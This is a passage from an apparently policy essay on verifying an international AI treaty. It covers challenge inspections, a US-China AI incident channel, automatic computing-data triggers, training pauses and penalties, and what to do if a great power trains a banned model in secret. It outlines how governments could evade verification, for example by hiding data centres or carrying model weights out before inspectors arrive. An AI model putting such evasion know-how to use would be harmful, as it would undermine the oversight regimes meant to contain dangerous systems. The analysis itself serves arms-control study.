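If the explanation fails, the accuser can ask the council for a challenge inspection. Once the council agrees, the host country has 24 hours to open the site, and foreign officials may meanwhile search people and vehicles that leave. These searches would close a gap in the chemical weapons rules that would let someone walk out with a model's weights on a drive. Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors, so the technical body keeps lists of approved names. If the council decided on the day the explanation arrived, inspectors could be inside the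 building six days after the complaint. But the draft sets no deadline for the council, and one member could delay the decision indefinitely.

The United States and China have started to build a permanent channel, though for a different purpose. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes government talks on AI as one of the most important results of the Beijing summit in May 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported on 24 September that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue. At a summit in Washington that week, they agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that they agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

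The US and Chinese governments do not yet use the same name for the technology. In the two announcements printed together in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls it "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese government calls it AI. This difference probably matters little for a telephone line, but it would matter in a treaty whose definitions decide what counts as a breach.

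Some people compared the U.S.-China alert channel for superintelligence incidents to the Cold War "red telephone", but it was unclear which incidents would justify using it (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two countries were still developing the channel in mid-November (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*, 2026). Five days later, EconoTimes found no public information on who would staff it or what either government should do after an alert (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026).

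Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the channel as a way for either government to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models. That would help if a company lost control of a model, but a government hiding a training run has no reason to report it. The channel could shorten a confrontation over a violation only if each government also had the right to question the other and a deadline for answering.

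Adding those would be easier than starting from nothing. A staffed line would be open all year, unlike the commission that dealt with the Krasnoyarsk radar. Practice would also help, as the title of an Institute for Security and Technology post by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) suggests: *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*. Officials who had already sorted out a few minor incidents would know whom to call and how the other side normally answers, so an evasive reply would stand out.

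Early exchanges can avoid secret programmes. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests limited sharing of information about emerging threats and of methods for detecting dangerous capabilities, with unofficial expert talks on less sensitive subjects. Kyle Chan of Brookings, cited by EconoTimes, would also begin with non-sensitive technical information, but he warns that distrust could hinder even this exchange.

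The rules should state what happens if an answer is missing or inadequate, because even a prompt answer can be useless, as Russia's was over Navalny's death. If failing to answer within five days led straight to an inspection, the accused state would gain little by stalling, and the two weeks for confrontation would be realistic.

### Automatic triggers and graduated penalties

Andersson Sundén and colleagues say challenge inspections go unused because few states want to accuse a violator that has a great power behind it. For AI, they propose that an unusual pattern in the computing data automatically trigger an inspection, so that no government would have to accuse anyone.

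Such a trigger would go off often. In the earlier example of a worldwide search of 30,000 data centres, an AI system raised 309 alarms, of which nine were real. The MIRI draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, or 40 in the United States and China together. A second, independent check that caught 90% of violations and wrongly flagged 10% of innocent sites would reduce the 309 alarms to about 38, of which about eight would be real. Inspectors could manage that number, but because only about one in five would be real, being flagged by both checks would justify an inspection but not a penalty. The Uppsala researchers leave the sensitivity of their triggers for later work.

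Alarms should be more accurate at declared sites with monitoring equipment, so a treaty could give those alarms more weight than a suspicious cooling tower in a satellite image.

Penalties could then increase as the evidence improved. Daley's examples include enhanced inspection and suspending states' access to each other's markets. Under the MIRI draft, the council can require more monitoring, order a state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions". The draft treats these actions, which include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and air strikes, as a last resort.

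The weak point is the council that makes the decision. In the MIRI draft, it starts with two members, the United States and China, and acts only by consensus, so either can block an inspection on its own territory. Barring the accuser and the accused from voting, as the chemical weapons rules do, would leave nobody to decide. A third member with a casting vote would break the tie, though neither country is likely to want another government in that position.

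Reversing the default, as snapback does, would work better: an inspection would go ahead unless both governments agreed to cancel it. This would let the United States and China decide on inspections in hours rather than four weeks, although sanctions by other countries would still take longer. The limit of 20 inspections a year would prevent either side from using them to harass the other.

### Which measures can a government take back?

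A state can act sooner if it can easily undo the action, because it then needs less proof. But most reversible measures would not stop a training run that has already begun.

| Measure | Can the accuser undo it? | Does it stop a run under way? |
|---|---|---|
| Extra inspections | Yes, though inspectors may learn secrets | No |
| Halt in chip deliveries | Yes, if suppliers can catch up later | No |
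| Suspended market access | Mostly | No |
| Pause in training, with inspectors on site | Yes, at the cost of the lost time | Yes, if the accused cooperates |
| Surrender of chips | Partly | Yes, if the accused cooperates |
| Sabotage or air strikes | No | Possibly |

A temporary pause is the most useful of these. In the budget, confirmation ends in week 10. If the accuser then allowed five days for an explanation and demanded a pause, the run could stop in week 11, at 42% complete. Allies and institutions could spend the following weeks deciding whether to make the pause permanent. If the charge proved false, the owner would resume the run from the last saved version of the model.

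If an H100 costs $30,000 and stays useful for about four years, an innocent owner of 160,000 of them would lose roughly $46 million in value during a two-week pause. The full cost would be higher because the owner would also fall behind competitors. The accuser could promise to pay compensation if it was wrong, which would discourage careless charges and make the pause easier to accept.

The MIRI draft includes a similar power for declared runs. Its technical body can order a pause if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities, although either council member can veto the order. A government hiding a data centre would probably refuse to pause work there. If the treaty treated that refusal as a violation, as Baker and colleagues suggest, the accuser could move to stronger measures at once.

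The pause only partly solves the problem. Someone could carry the saved weights away before inspectors arrived to search people leaving, or may have already done so in the first ten weeks.

### Does a faster response make mistakes more dangerous?

An AI agreement with deadlines of a few days could push analysts into the kind of mistake US agencies made about Iraq's weapons in 2002. EconoTimes reports a related warning by Christopher LaRoche in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He argues that Washington and Beijing have no shared criteria for when an incident deserves notice or how to respond, so one could mistake a technical event for an attack.

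Scher and colleagues think short deadlines could reduce this danger. They hope that states expecting a ruling within days will wait for it before using force, but they concede that no agreement can stop a state from acting when it thinks its security depends on it. Their argument is plausible, because a government that expects inspectors inside a suspect site next week has less reason to bomb it today than one facing years of talks, as Israel feared over al-Kibar.

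Other parts of their draft are riskier. The draft lets a state take protective actions on "credible evidence" and skip sanctions in an emergency, with the council reviewing the action only afterwards. Scher and colleagues defend this openness about force by arguing that states would consider force anyway, and that clear rules deter cheating and limit abuse. The draft also asks members not to treat a measured protective action as a provocation, but a nuclear-armed state whose data centre had just been destroyed would probably disregard that clause. Automatic rules are much safer if they apply only to questions, inspections and pauses, and leave decisions about force to accountable leaders.

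*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critique posted on LessWrong, argues that the AI Futures Project's Plan A has too few rules. Under the plan, the United States and China place their AI chips where each could destroy the other's, but would lose its own by doing so. The critique objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes short of that destruction. In the plan's scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on models that keep learning while they work. Chinese regulators consider the method safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that binds both countries. The critic doubts that either country would give a rival so much power over its economy on those terms.

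One of the scenario's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to include. He thought open research and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present situation even if governments had to improvise in each dispute, and he offered to adopt a better procedure if somebody proposed one. The critic answered that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can show whether missiles are on their way, whereas warning signs in AI would depend on experts who often disagree. The critic added that a country whose economy relied less on AI chips might destroy everyone's chips for reasons unrelated to safety.

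The critic is right about the gap, and the deadlines in the MIRI draft would partly fill it. Its five-day limit for answers and 24-hour limit for access would help establish whether someone had trained a model in secret. They would not have settled the dispute in the scenario, where both governments knew the facts but disagreed about the danger. For that, the two countries would need a rule for new methods, such as a short pause while experts from both sides test them, and someone to decide if the experts could not agree.

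### What remains if the accused is a great power?

The budget assumes that an institution's decision leads to a response within four weeks. This is believable for a small country, since most of its chips and many of the parts it needs come from abroad. But the United States and China can ignore an institution's decision, as Russia and China did when UN sanctions on Iran returned.

Trade measures may also have lost some of their force. BigGo Finance reports that the United States tightened its limits on AI chip exports to China just before the Shenzhen summit. That leaves Washington with fewer chip sales it could threaten to cut off. It could offer to relax the limits as part of an agreement and suspend the sales if China cheated, which would make Daley's penalty of lost market access more serious. China would have to decide whether to rely on those sales.

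Governments could instead slow violators down by dismantling existing AI chips and the industry that makes them. Scher and colleagues discuss this option, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, so a response delay of several months would be harmless. They propose keeping the chips because people could go on using existing AI models safely, and they trust verification and political will to prevent a sudden breakout. That trust is easier to justify for smaller states than for the two that would run the council.

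The accuser can also respond by resuming its own training, which requires no ally's consent and no vote. Daley's example agreement suits this response because it does not cap what either country may build. It gives each side warning, so neither has to prepare constantly for a surprise. In the budget, confirmation and the internal decision are complete by week 12. An accuser with 500,000 H100-equivalents ready could then perform 10^27 operations in 58 days and finish in week 21, five weeks before the violator.

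This is what Iklé calls a restorative measure, and it will probably end the agreement. Daley adds that a country would have little reason to give such warning if it expected a large lead to bring a lasting advantage.

Building a second model in response makes sense if the two countries mainly fear falling behind each other, because it restores the balance. But if they agreed to the limit because any model of that size could be catastrophic, as Scher and colleagues believe of superintelligence, a second model adds to the danger. The accuser would then have to either persuade the violator to stop or use force against a nuclear power.
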